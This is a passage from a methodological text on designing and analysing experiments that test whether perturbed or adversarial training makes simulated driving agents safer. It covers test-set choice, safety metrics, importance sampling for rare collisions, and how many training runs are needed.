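The two main effects always add up to the effect of the package, which is 18 here. But density's main effect of 7 overstates what someone would gain by using density alone, since dense traffic adds only 2 points when the drivers are calm.

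The design uses training runs efficiently. With 40 runs, ten in each cell, each main effect compares 20 runs with 20 others, just as it would if the researcher had used all 40 to study that effect alone. The estimate of the interaction is less precise. If scores vary equally in every cell and each cell has $n$ runs, its standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, compared with $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for a main effect, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. Estimating the interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs.

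Rana and Malhi held traffic density fixed but changed acceleration and steering together. Zhang and colleagues separated the factors more fully by training agents on scenarios that varied only in road layout, only in the behaviour of other vehicles, or in both, with the same total number of scenarios. The agents collided in 7.0, 2.2 and 2.6 percent of test scenarios respectively. Adding varied behaviour to varied layouts therefore cut collisions by 4.4 percentage points, while adding varied layouts to varied behaviour made almost no difference. Without a fourth group trained with neither kind of variety, we can't tell whether varied layouts help when other vehicles always behave the same way.

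### Placebo arms

Perturbed training makes the simulator both more dangerous and more varied, and the variety may help by itself. A placebo arm tests this by adding the same amount of randomness where it is harmless. On a divided highway, the placebo simulator could use the same random draws as the treated simulator to make cars beyond the central barrier drive erratically, while the cars around the agent drive normally. The agent must be able to see the cars beyond the barrier, or the placebo is a second control arm. If placebo agents do as well as treated agents on the risky test set, the added danger was unnecessary.

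The researcher also has to check that the placebo is harmless, because a change that looks minor can hurt performance. In Wang and Liu's experiment, random clutter, such as a few onions left on a counter, cut the score from 342 to 88. A simple way to test the placebo is to run finished control agents in the placebo simulator. If it is harmless, their crash rate should stay the same.

Matching the amount of randomness takes some care if the two noise distributions have different shapes. When Chen and colleagues compared uniform and bell-shaped noise in the reward, they gave both a standard deviation of 0.5. Uniform noise between $-a$ and $a$ has a standard deviation of $a/\sqrt{3}$, so they set $a$ to 0.866.

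Wang and Liu separated the effect of extra practice from that of varied practice, though they did not include a true placebo. Their method takes agents that have trained for 10 million steps and teaches them to act in cluttered kitchens roughly as they would in a clean one. The agents then train for another 8 million steps on a mixture of clean, randomly cluttered and deliberately awkward kitchens. One comparison group trained for longer in the clean kitchen, and another trained on the same mixture without the teaching stage.

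When the attack algorithm chose the clutter, agents given extra clean practice averaged 18 points over the six layouts, those trained in varied kitchens averaged 129, and those trained with the full method averaged 164. So longer practice doesn't explain the full method's gain, and varied kitchens alone produced about three quarters of it. In two of the six layouts, the agents trained in varied kitchens did better than those trained with the full method.

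### CRRL: training and a recovery module

*CRRL* (Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen, 2026) used four conditions to separate the effect of training from the effect of a safety device. Its cars drive in the CARLA simulator and often get stuck. The safety device is a recovery module, a set of hand-written rules that takes over when a car crashes, leaves the road or stalls, and tries to reverse or steer it out. In the new training, a pretrained driving agent practises alongside the module. During recoveries, the agent earns a bonus for actions that a causal model, fitted to driving logs, rates as unlikely to cause a collision. The design would work just as well for perturbed training, although this training isn't perturbed in the strict sense.

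The table gives the average reward over 20 test episodes in each scenario.

| Condition | Driver | Recovery module | Straight road | Roundabout | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pretrained | None | 92.39 | 56.56 | −47.95 |
| B | Pretrained | Tries moves in a fixed order | −44.33 | −3.89 | −66.67 |
| C | Newly trained | Tries moves in a fixed order | 50.68 | 98.57 | −4.26 |
| D | Newly trained | Picks the move with the lowest predicted risk | 34.06 | 69.92 | 31.69 |

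B minus A measures the effect of giving a driver a module it has never practised with. Reward falls by 137, 60 and 19 points in the three scenarios. C minus B holds the module fixed and measures the effect of the training, which raises reward by 95, 102 and 62 points, although the roundabout gain is not statistically significant. D minus C measures the effect of the smarter choice of recovery moves. Reward changes by −17, −29 and +36 points, and only the gain at the T-junction is significant.

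Part of the gain from B to C, which Fatima and colleagues treat as their central result, only offsets the large drop in performance that the module caused in the pretrained driver. Compared with the original driver without a module (A), C is 42 points worse on the straight road, 42 better at the roundabout and 44 better at the T-junction. C also crashes more, with collisions on the straight road rising from 0.85 per episode in A to about 3.95. Collisions don't differ significantly between B and C, so the module is the likelier cause.

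The paper reports a 45.1 percent loss on the straight road from adding the module, but a fall from 92.39 to −44.33 is 148 percent. The 45.1 percent figure matches the fall from A to C. The reported 1,897 percent gain from B to D at the roundabout is so large only because B's average reward was close to zero.

Training here combined several changes. The new driver practised for up to a million steps (2,000 episodes of 500 steps) beyond its 2 million steps of pretraining, while the old driver stayed frozen. The new driver also had a different reward function, experience with the module, and the causal bonus. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the causal training from that of exposure to recovery. To isolate the causal model's contribution, they would need another driver that practised for just as long with the same module and basic reward, but without the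 model's guidance.

The design also lacks a condition with the newly trained driver and no module. Call it E. Fatima and colleagues argue that training teaches the driver to cooperate with the module, which is a claim about an interaction:

$$(C - B) - (E - A)$$

If the training helped just as much without the module, it would have produced a better driver but not a more cooperative one.

In place of E, they examine roundabout episodes in which the module never had to act. In nine such episodes the driver in condition C averaged 337.51, against 94.43 for condition A. However, the module stays idle only if the car never crashes, stalls or leaves the road, so this comparison uses only the new driver's best episodes. The module also stayed idle in six episodes of condition B, so the pretrained driver was on its own, as in A. Those six averaged 209.57, while all 20 episodes in A averaged 56.56.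 Selecting trouble-free episodes apparently raised the same driver's score by about 150 points.

Condition E would have needed no further training because the new driver already existed. Testing it with the module switched off would have taken 60 drives, 20 in each of the three scenarios.

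## Choosing the test scenarios and what to measure in them

Once the agents are trained, researchers have to choose where to test them and what to record, and either choice can favour one arm. Control agents learned to drive in the ordinary simulator, so they have an advantage in ordinary test scenarios, just as treated agents do with the hazards they trained on. A fair comparison also needs hazards that are new to both arms.

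### Three test sets

A study of perturbed training therefore needs at least three test sets: regular scenarios, risky scenarios of the kind used in training, and risky scenarios of another kind. The invented scores below, which count collision-free episodes out of 100, illustrate why all three are needed. The treated agents trained among cars that cut in.

| | Regular | Cut-ins | Sudden braking (new to both arms) |
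|---|---|---|---|
| Control agents | 96 | 60 | 60 |
| Treated agents, case 1 | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| Treated agents, case 2 | 95 | 80 | 74 |

With only the first two test sets, a researcher would report the same 20-point gain in risky traffic in both cases. In case 1, the agents have learned to handle cut-ins and almost nothing else, so the gain mostly reflects familiarity with the perturbation. What the agents learned in case 2 also helps them with a different hazard, which is what people usually mean by robustness.

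Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recommends that researchers state which environments they used for training and which for evaluation, keep the two separate if possible, and compare algorithms only on the evaluation set. Castro's main example is Atari games, where researchers can tune an algorithm's settings on a few games and then train new agents on others. The advice matters more for perturbed training because the agents themselves have practised in the training environments. Following it strictly would leave only the third test set for the main comparison. The other two are still useful because the familiar hazards show whether the treatment worked at all, and the regular scenarios show how much it reduced ordinary performance.

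Test scenarios can differ from training scenarios to varying degrees. The smallest change is a new seed with the same kind of hazard, and a larger one is a new dose of that hazard. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained agents at one traffic density, with 24 other cars spaced 10 to 20 metres apart. It then tested them at six densities, from 8 widely spaced cars to 44 cars only 5 to 10 metres apart.

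Test scenarios can also use new tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) describes a robot-control model that learned to handle five families of disturbance from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement. On different tasks with the same families of disturbance, it scored 91.7 percent when the robot's starting state changed but only 20.8 percent when the camera's calibration changed. If the ability to handle a familiar kind of disturbance can transfer this badly to a new task, a good score on familiar hazards is weak evidence of how an agent will perform on unfamiliar ones.

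*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) suggests one reason training may not carry over. Many adversaries are designed only to cause collisions, so an agent can learn to avoid particular kinds of collision but remain vulnerable to other failures, such as driving off the road. The third test set should therefore include some failures other than collisions.

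### An early example from 2019

Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) ran one of the earlier comparisons of this kind in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, using a car on a simulated speedway. Their design is still instructive, although their algorithms are now dated. They tested every agent under three conditions. In the first, nothing interfered with the car. In the second, the car took one random action after every ten of the agent's actions. In the third, a trained adversary chose that extra action.

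The table gives the average penalty per episode for getting stuck or damaging the car, so scores closer to zero are better. All five conditions use the same kind of network. The risk-averse agents also avoid actions whose predicted value is uncertain.

| Training | No interference | Random actions | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
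| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Random actions, risk-averse | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary, risk-averse | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A researcher who tested the two risk-averse agents only without interference would have missed the difference between them. They are practically tied in that test, but against the adversary, the agent that trained with random actions has a penalty 20 times as large as the other's.

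Agents that trained with an adversary did better on the random test than agents that trained with random actions (−0.5 against −1.0, without risk aversion), so familiarity with the test conditions doesn't explain all of the results. The adversarial test is harder to interpret because Pan and colleagues don't specify whether they used the same adversary in training and testing. If they did, the agents that trained with it had an advantage. The table also reports "average best" scores, which may overstate the performance of agents whose scores rose and fell during training.

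### Aiming the adversary

When an adversary generates the risky test set, researchers have to decide which agents it should attack. As *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* points out, an agent's weaknesses change as it improves, and an adversary with a fixed strategy stops finding them. If researchers build the test set by attacking only control agents, treated agents face attacks designed for control agents and may look more robust than they are. Attacking each agent separately removes that bias, but then the two arms are tested on different scenarios. A reasonable compromise is to attack agents from both arms, pool equal numbers of scenarios from each arm, and test every agent on all of them.

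The scenarios should also be survivable. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei et al., 2025) describes generators that search aggressively for collisions and produce cars that spin in place or make physically impossible turns into the agent's path. Both arms will crash in such scenarios, which makes the effect of perturbed training look smaller. Suppose 50 of 100 scenarios are unavoidable, and in the other 50 the control agents crash 20 times and the treated agents 10 times. Perturbed training has halved the avoidable collisions, but the overall collision rate falls only from 70 to 60 percent. Scenarios that no agent could fail also make the effect look smaller. Researchers can screen out both kinds if they do so before comparing the arms.

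### Weighting the test sets

To combine several test sets into one number, a researcher has to choose weights, whether deliberately or not. If $\tau_k$ is the effect on test set $k$ and $w_k$ is that set's weight, the combined effect is

$$\tau_w = \sum_k w_k \tau_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

With equal weights, the invented effects used to check the 2021 highway study's formula (+0.10 in risky traffic and +0.02 in regular traffic) averaged 0.06. If risky scenarios make up 1 percent of driving, the average is

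$$0.01 \times 0.10 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0208$$

Pooling episodes also weights each set by its number of episodes, often unintentionally. If a study averages 300 risky episodes and 100 regular ones together, the risky set gets a weight of 75 percent and the result is 0.08.

The other hypothetical agent from that check, with effects of +0.25 and −0.13, does better overall only if risky traffic has a weight above 34 percent. Weighting by share of driving isn't always right, since someone mainly concerned about deaths might prefer to weight scenarios by expected injuries. It is best to fix the weights before seeing the results.

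Castro compared two algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, on different subsets of Atari games and found that their ranking could change dramatically with the subset. He recommends analysing results game by game and relying less on averages, which is another reason to report the effect on each test set separately.

### Reward, collisions and progress

Researchers also have to choose an outcome. All the common ones can improve without the driving becoming safer.

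| Outcome | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Average reward | Faster driving can make up for extra crashes |
| Collisions per episode | A car that hardly moves does well |
| Route completion | A reckless car may finish more routes |
| Average speed | It often rises with recklessness |
| Mean of the worst episodes | It depends on very few episodes |

Ranking agents by average reward can favor one that crashes more often. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, cars had to merge onto a highway while other cars sometimes forced their way across. An agent trained with plain DQN crashed in 38 percent of episodes and earned an average reward of 98.5. Another agent, which checked each action against a safe-distance rule, crashed in only 10.3 percent but earned 94.6.

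Reward can also stay the same when an agent is struggling, because agents can partly compensate for problems such as moderate sensor noise. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, disturbed 21 trained agents in 168 trials and tested whether automatic monitors detected the disturbances. A monitor that tracked reward detected 44.0 percent of them. One that tracked how well observations, actions and outcomes predicted each other detected 89.3 percent. The second monitor had an advantage, because a change in any of four signals could trigger it. Such a change also isn't necessarily harmful.

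Collision rates are closer to what most people mean by safety, but collisions per episode can make slow agents look safer than they are, because they cover less distance. In the extreme case, a car parked on an empty road never crashes. Suppose control agents drive at 20 metres per second in 40-second episodes, covering about 80 kilometres in 100 episodes, and crash 10 times. Treated agents drive at half the speed, cover 40 kilometres, and crash 5 times. Collisions per episode have halved, but both groups crash once every 8 kilometres.

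An agent can also avoid collisions while failing at its task. In Yan and colleagues' highway-exit test, one method avoided collisions in 97.8 percent of episodes but took the exit in only 0.10 percent. The method switches to a rule-based driver whenever the learned agent's choice looks unsafe. That driver is a car-following model, so it may have kept following traffic past the exit.

It therefore helps to look at safety and progress together. Yan and colleagues plot the collision-free rate against average speed for each method and traffic density, so the best results lie in the upper right. The plain reinforcement-learning agent drove fast, but its safety fell the most as traffic became denser. Their own method stayed near the upper right at every density. (The top speed was only 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour, so it isn't clear that the results apply to real highway speeds.)

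On such a plot, perturbed training is clearly better if it moves agents up without moving them left. If the treated agents are both safer and slower, the researcher can limit the control agents' speed to match the treated agents' average and test them again. If the control agents' collision rate falls just as far, the treated agents may have learned little more than to slow down, which would be the timid driving that *From Attacks to Curricula* warns about.

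Some benchmarks combine safety and progress in one score, which can create incentives of its own. *SimLingo* (2025) describes the driving score of Leaderboard 2.0, a ranking of agents in the CARLA simulator. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor below 1 for every infraction. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), agents often benefited from stopping early to avoid further penalties, and version 2.1 changed the formula to encourage them to finish. *Safety2Drive* (2025) uses a penalty that adds infractions instead of multiplying them:

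$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $c_j$ is their severity, which is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting another vehicle.

Suppose a car would hit four vehicles over a full route, at even intervals, and the multiplying formula uses a factor of 0.6 for each collision.

| | Stop halfway, 2 collisions | Finish, 4 collisions |
|---|---|---|
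| Multiplying | 50 × 0.6² = 18 | 100 × 0.6⁴ = 13 |
| Adding | 50 / (1 + 1.4) = 21 | 100 / (1 + 2.8) = 26 |

Under the adding formula, an agent scores more by continuing, at least when collisions are evenly spaced. But if the first half of the route is clear and the second half brings two collisions, stopping halfway earns 50 points, while finishing earns only 42. A treated agent could raise its driving score by stopping before the dangerous part, so researchers should also report collisions and route completion separately.

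### The worst episodes

An average can hide a few disastrous episodes. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst ones. For a return $R$ and a share $\alpha$, such as 5 percent, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}[\,R \mid R \le q_\alpha\,]$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the return that a share $\alpha$ of episodes fall at or below. With 100 test episodes and $\alpha = 0.05$, a researcher sorts the returns and averages the lowest five.

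For example, suppose a control agent earns 38 points in 95 episodes and 5 points in the other five, when it crashes early. A treated agent earns 36 points in 95 episodes and 20 points in its worst five.

| | Mean return | Mean of the worst 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 36.35 | 5 |
| Treated agent | 35.20 | 20 |
| Effect | −1.15 | +15 |

Perturbed training slightly worsens mean performance but greatly improves CVaR. The effect on CVaR is a different estimand from the average treatment effect because it compares the worst outcomes in two distributions. The treated agent's five worst episodes may have different test seeds from the control agent's five worst.

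The main weakness of CVaR is that it discards most of the data, so 100 episodes here give only five useful numbers per agent. Pan and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that estimate risk from ordinary sampled episodes, which may never include a disaster. If they don't include one, the worst 5 percent are just the slowest safe drives.

### Counting rare collisions

Collision counts have a similar problem. Suppose the control agent crashes in 14 of 100 test episodes and the treated agent in 8 of 100. The difference is 6 percentage points, and its approximate 95 percent interval is

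$$0.06 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.14 \times 0.86}{100} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{100}} = 0.06 \pm 0.086$$

The data are therefore compatible with anything from about 15 points fewer collisions to about 3 points more. This interval accounts only for chance variation between test episodes, and variation between training runs would widen it.

A record of no collisions can also be weak evidence of safety. If an agent's true collision rate is $p$, the probability of no collisions in 100 independent episodes is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is still 5 percent when $p$ is 0.03. Zero collisions in 100 episodes therefore can't rule out a rate near 3 percent. *Safe Start* (2026) notes that for very rare events, plain counting will more likely than not give an estimate of zero. If neither arm has a collision, the estimated effect is also zero, even if one arm's true collision rate is ten times the other's.

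O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the typical size of the error relative to the true rate, for $N$ episodes:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

To estimate the collision rate with a relative standard error of 10 percent, a researcher needs to observe about 100 collisions, however rare they are. If the agent collides once per 100,000 episodes, that takes about 10 million episodes.

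Near misses are more common than crashes, but counting them can rank agents in the wrong order. O'Kelly and colleagues record the shortest time-to-collision in each episode. This is how soon two vehicles would hit each other if they continued as they were, so it takes no account of how well a driver reacts. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) tested two simulated cars in traffic modelled on real driving data. The second car looked more dangerous because it kept shorter gaps and had shorter times to collision, but it crashed only once per 1.54 million miles, compared with once per 513,000 miles for the first.

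### Making collisions more common without bias

*Importance sampling* is a way to estimate a small collision rate without waiting for ordinary traffic to produce collisions. The researcher makes dangerous scenarios more common than they really are, then gives each collision a smaller weight to compensate. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard estimator, which in this setting is

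$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{collision in } x_i\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the agent collides and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if the test can produce every scenario in which the agent could collide.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of every 1,000 ordinary episodes, and the agent crashes in 20 percent of those episodes and no others. The true collision rate is 0.0002. A thousand ordinary episodes would most likely contain no collisions at all. If the researcher puts a cut-in into half of the test episodes instead, the agent will crash about 100 times in 1,000 episodes. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

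$$\frac{100 \times 0.002}{1{,}000} = 0.0002$$

Its standard error is about 9.5 percent of the true rate. Plain counting would need roughly 555,000 episodes to do as well.

Feng and colleagues used this idea on a larger scale. They estimated the collision rate of each of two cars to within about 30 percent, at 90 percent confidence. In ordinary simulated traffic, this took 44 million tests for the first car and 141 million for the second. With importance sampling, it took about 500 times fewer tests for the first and 6,000 times fewer for the second.

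In the altered traffic, the second car averaged 0.046 collisions per 400-metre test. Its rate in ordinary traffic was one crash per 1.54 million miles, or about 0.00000016 per test, so the average collision in the altered traffic had a weight of about 3.5 millionths. An unweighted collision rate from an adversarial test set can still be useful for comparing agents under stress, but it doesn't estimate how often they would crash on the road.

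### When the weights are extreme

Importance sampling works badly when the test rarely includes a scenario that matters. Suppose that a lorry also drifts out of its lane in one of every 1,000 ordinary episodes, and that the agent in the example crashes in 20 percent of these. The true collision rate is now 0.0004. But the researcher designed the test with cut-ins in mind, so it includes a drifting lorry in only one of every 100,000 episodes. A collision with a drifting lorry therefore has a weight of 0.001/0.00001 = 100.

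A test of 1,000 episodes has about a 99.8 percent chance of containing no such collision. The estimate is then close to 0.0002, half the true value, and its standard error does not reflect the missing collisions. In the rare test with one such collision, the collision adds 100/1,000 = 0.1 to the estimate, which is 250 times the true rate. These rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates, so the method is correct on average even though almost every individual test gives a wrong estimate.

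This can badly distort a treatment effect. Suppose the agent above is a control agent, and perturbed training teaches the treated agent to handle cut-ins but not lorries. The true collision rate falls from 0.0004 to 0.0002, but the test designed around cut-ins will usually show a fall from 0.0002 to zero, as if perturbed training had eliminated collisions. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that when researchers reuse a sampler designed for one set of failures on a larger set, the estimate's variance can become arbitrarily large as the chance of drawing the new failures approaches zero.

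Long episodes make extreme weights more likely. If the researcher changes how other cars behave at every step, the weight of an episode is the product of the ratios at all the steps, and many modest ratios can multiply to something huge or tiny. Feng and colleagues cite a lower bound on the variance of a single weighted test, relative to the squared collision rate:

$$e^{D} - 1$$

Here $D$ measures how far the test's scenario probabilities are from the ideal ones, and it grows with every altered manoeuvre. If each altered manoeuvre adds 0.01 to $D$, altering 320 of them (8 cars for 40 steps) gives a bound of about 23.5, while altering 5 gives about 0.05.

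Feng and colleagues therefore alter only the manoeuvres that matter most, and at most one car at a time. They changed fewer than 2 percent of the manoeuvres near the car being tested, or fewer than two per test on average. Even then, the chosen car follows its ordinary behaviour with probability $\varepsilon$, so no single ratio can exceed $1/\varepsilon$. They recommend setting $\varepsilon$ to about 0.5, and at 0.5 the limit is 2.

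A similar mixture would help in the lorry example. If half of the test episodes came from ordinary traffic, no weight could exceed 2, and a collision with a lorry would add at most 0.002 to the estimate instead of 0.1. However, a test of 1,000 episodes would have only about a 10 percent chance of including such a collision. The mixture therefore prevents extreme estimates, but the test would probably still miss a hazard this rare if the researcher had overlooked it.

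O'Kelly and colleagues used a different safeguard in their highway simulation, limiting how far the altered traffic could depart from ordinary traffic. The gain was smaller, with importance sampling reducing the variance by a factor of 2 to 16 compared with plain counting at 100,000 episodes each, depending on how dangerous an event had to be to count. They also ran 1.3 million ordinary episodes as a reference. For times to collision below 0.19 seconds, the estimated rate was 0.00133 in the reference episodes and 0.00108 with importance sampling, about 2.5 standard errors lower. The difference could be due to chance, but it could also arise if importance sampling missed a few heavily weighted events.

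Extreme weights can be harmless when they occur only in very improbable scenarios (*Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, 2026), but even an estimator with finite variance can be unstable with a limited number of samples (*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, 2026). A simple check is how much of each arm's estimated collision rate comes from its most heavily weighted collision. If the share is large, the estimate needs more episodes. Even if it is small, the test may have missed a hazard such as the lorry, so it is also worth running some scenarios designed around the other arm's failures.

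## How many training runs and test episodes are needed

When a claim is about a way of training, each training run counts as one observation, no matter how many episodes its agent drives afterwards. Adding test episodes therefore doesn't make up for having few runs, even though episodes take much less compute. The invented success rates below come from five runs per arm, all with different training seeds. Each agent drives 200 test episodes, and an episode without a collision is a success.

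| Run | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.74 |

### Runs or episodes

The treated agents' success rate is 5 percentage points higher. A researcher might pool the 1,000 episodes in each arm and treat them as independent, which gives a 95 percent interval of

$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{1{,}000}} = 0.05 \pm 0.037$$

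or about 1.3 to 8.7 points. The interval excludes zero, so the gain looks solid.

However, every 200 episodes share an agent, and a lucky training run raises all 200 results together. With runs as the units, each arm has five observations, with standard deviations of 0.0700 and 0.0718:

$$0.05 \pm 2.306\sqrt{\frac{0.0700^2}{5} + \frac{0.0718^2}{5}} = 0.05 \pm 0.103$$

The interval now runs from −5.3 to 15.3 points, so perturbed training may have helped or hurt. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.306 because five runs per arm give only a rough estimate of the spread.

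The narrower interval compares only these ten agents and ignores how different the next ten could be.

It takes very little similarity between episodes to cause this problem. In the example, the correlation between two episodes driven by the same agent is only about $\rho = 0.023$. With $m$ episodes per run, the variance of an arm's average is larger than it would be for independent episodes by a factor of

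$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 199 \times 0.023 \approx 5.6$$

A thousand episodes per arm are therefore worth about 180 independent ones.

Running more test episodes per agent would barely narrow the interval. With 200 episodes per agent, chance in the test alone would spread the success rates by about 3 points, but the observed spread is about 7. Testing each agent on an unlimited number of episodes would remove only the spread due to chance in the test, which is the smaller part, and would shrink the interval from ±10.3 points to about ±9.4. Training five more agents per arm would shrink it to ±6.7, assuming the same spread. Even with the total kept at 1,000 episodes per arm, testing ten agents on 100 episodes each would give an interval of about ±7.2.

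### Runs, scenarios or repeats

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, uses a formula that splits the uncertainty into separate terms. For an arm's average score $\bar{y}$, it is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed} \times \text{scenario}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of training runs, $n_m$ is the number of test scenarios, and $n_r$ is the number of times each agent repeats each scenario. The first variance, $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$, measures how much agents from different training seeds differ in overall skill. The second measures how much their strengths differ from scenario to scenario, for example if one agent copes well with roundabouts and another with merging. The third, evaluation noise, measures how much the result changes when the same agent repeats the same scenario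 with new random draws. If a test seed fixes everything in the scenario and the agent always picks the same action in the same situation, this noise is zero and repeats add no information.

More runs reduce all three terms. More scenarios reduce the last two, and more repeats reduce only the last. So if agents differ mainly in overall skill, only more training runs will help much.

When new scenarios are easy to generate, as they are in most simulators, they are a better use of test time than repeats. Running 200 scenarios once each gives the same noise term as running 100 scenarios twice each, but the term for variation between scenarios is twice as large with 100 scenarios. Repeats are mostly useful when scenarios are limited or when the researcher wants to measure the noise itself.

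When two arms use separate seeds, the variance of the difference between them is the sum of their variances. If both arms face the same scenarios, differences in difficulty that affect both equally cancel out, but variation in the effect of perturbed training does not. For example, perturbed training might help a lot at intersections and not at all on open roads. A claim about scenarios outside the test set therefore needs a fourth term, the variance of the effect between scenarios divided by $n_m$, and adding training runs won't reduce it.

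The formula also shows how to divide a budget. Suppose every episode uses a new scenario, so the last two terms merge into a single variance per episode, $\sigma^2_e$. If one training run costs as much as $k$ test episodes, the most precise design for a given budget tests each agent on

$$m = \sqrt{k\,\frac{\sigma^2_e}{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}}$$

episodes. In the ten-run example, $\sigma^2_e$ is about 0.175 and $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ is about 0.0041. If a training run costs as much as 3,000 test episodes, the best number is about 350 per agent, and the rest of the budget should go on more training runs.

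### The XLand-MiniGrid audit

Researchers have long applied this kind of analysis to test scores and ratings. Reveron-Fonseca used it to audit a comparison between two kinds of neural network playing a small game in XLand-MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds. The agent has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball on a 7-by-7 grid, but it sees only a 5-by-5 patch in front of it. An LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, did much better than an MLP, which responds only to its current view. The obvious explanation was that memory helps when the ball is out of sight.

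Reveron-Fonseca trained an LSTM and an MLP from the same 30 seeds, making 60 runs, and tested every finished agent on 64 maps. Each agent then repeated the test three more times with new random draws, which made it possible to separate evaluation noise from real differences. The LSTM succeeded in 84.0 percent of episodes and the MLP in 58.9 percent, a gap of 25.1 percentage points (95 percent interval 20.8 to 29.5). The LSTM did better on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other.

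Evaluation noise made up only 25 percent of the variation in the gap from seed to seed, so most of the variation reflected real differences between the pairs of runs. Noise dominated some other measures, such as a yes/no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task, which required a success rate of at least 75 percent in two consecutive checks during training. About 76 percent of the variation in this verdict was noise, and replaying the same saved LSTM agents changed it for 8 of the 30 runs. The 76 percent is a rough estimate, since the data were also compatible with no real differences between seeds. The threshold amplifies noise because one lucky or unlucky map, out of only 32 per check, could decide the verdict for an agent near 75 percent.

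The table shows how many pairs of runs a researcher would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. "One test" means each agent plays each map once.

| Real gap | Success rate, one test | Success rate, three tests | Verdict, one test | Verdict, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 3 | 24 | 12 |
| 10 points | 11 | 9 | 93 | 46 |
| 5 points | 43 | 36 | 369 | 183 |

Repeating the test halves the number of runs needed for the noisy verdict but makes little difference for the success rate, as the formula predicts. Even with unlimited repeats, detecting a 5-point gap in success rate would take more than 30 pairs. Researchers studying perturbed training would probably lose a lot of precision in the same way if they classed each agent as safe or unsafe instead of reporting collision rates.

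The size of the gap also varied from map to map. Estimating it to within 5 points would take 21 pairs of runs for the same 64 maps, but 178 pairs for new maps. Adding test maps would take far less compute than adding runs.

### A precise estimate with the wrong explanation

Thirty pairs of runs had left no reasonable doubt that the gap was real, but besides having memory, the LSTM was nearly four times as large as the MLP and could count steps. Counting helps because the reward for finding the ball shrinks with time and the episode ends after 32 steps. To separate these explanations, Reveron-Fonseca trained more agents for 50% longer and tested them on 64 new maps. In the table, "Clock" means that the network also receives the current step number as input.

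| Agent | Success on new maps (percent) |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.0 |
| LSTM with its memory erased at every step | 67.0 |
| LSTM with its memory erased, plus clock | 91.5 |
| MLP of the same size as the LSTM | 65.1 |
| MLP of the same size, plus clock | 91.7 |
| Small MLP | 61.9 |
| Small MLP, plus clock | 90.7 |

The LSTM beat the equally large MLP with a clock by 3.3 points (interval 0.9 to 6.0), less than the 15 points that Reveron-Fonseca had set before training these agents as the smallest gap that would support the memory explanation. On the ten seeds that every kind of agent shared, the small MLP trailed the LSTM by 34 points. The clock accounted for 78 percent of that gap, the larger network for 9 percent, and whatever else the LSTM does for the remaining 13 percent. Reveron-Fonseca could also recover the step number fairly accurately from the trained LSTM's internal state with a simple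 linear model.

Reveron-Fonseca added some of these comparisons after seeing earlier results, and several rest on only ten seeds. But the clock raised success by 24 to 29 points, with gains on every seed, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The results come from one small task and one learning algorithm. Other studies can use the method, but they may need more than ten or eleven pairs of runs.

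### How easily chance produces a difference

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, gave the best-known early warning against relying on a small number of runs. They trained ten agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using the same algorithm and settings and changing only the random seed. They then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a significance test of the difference gave $p = 0.0016$.

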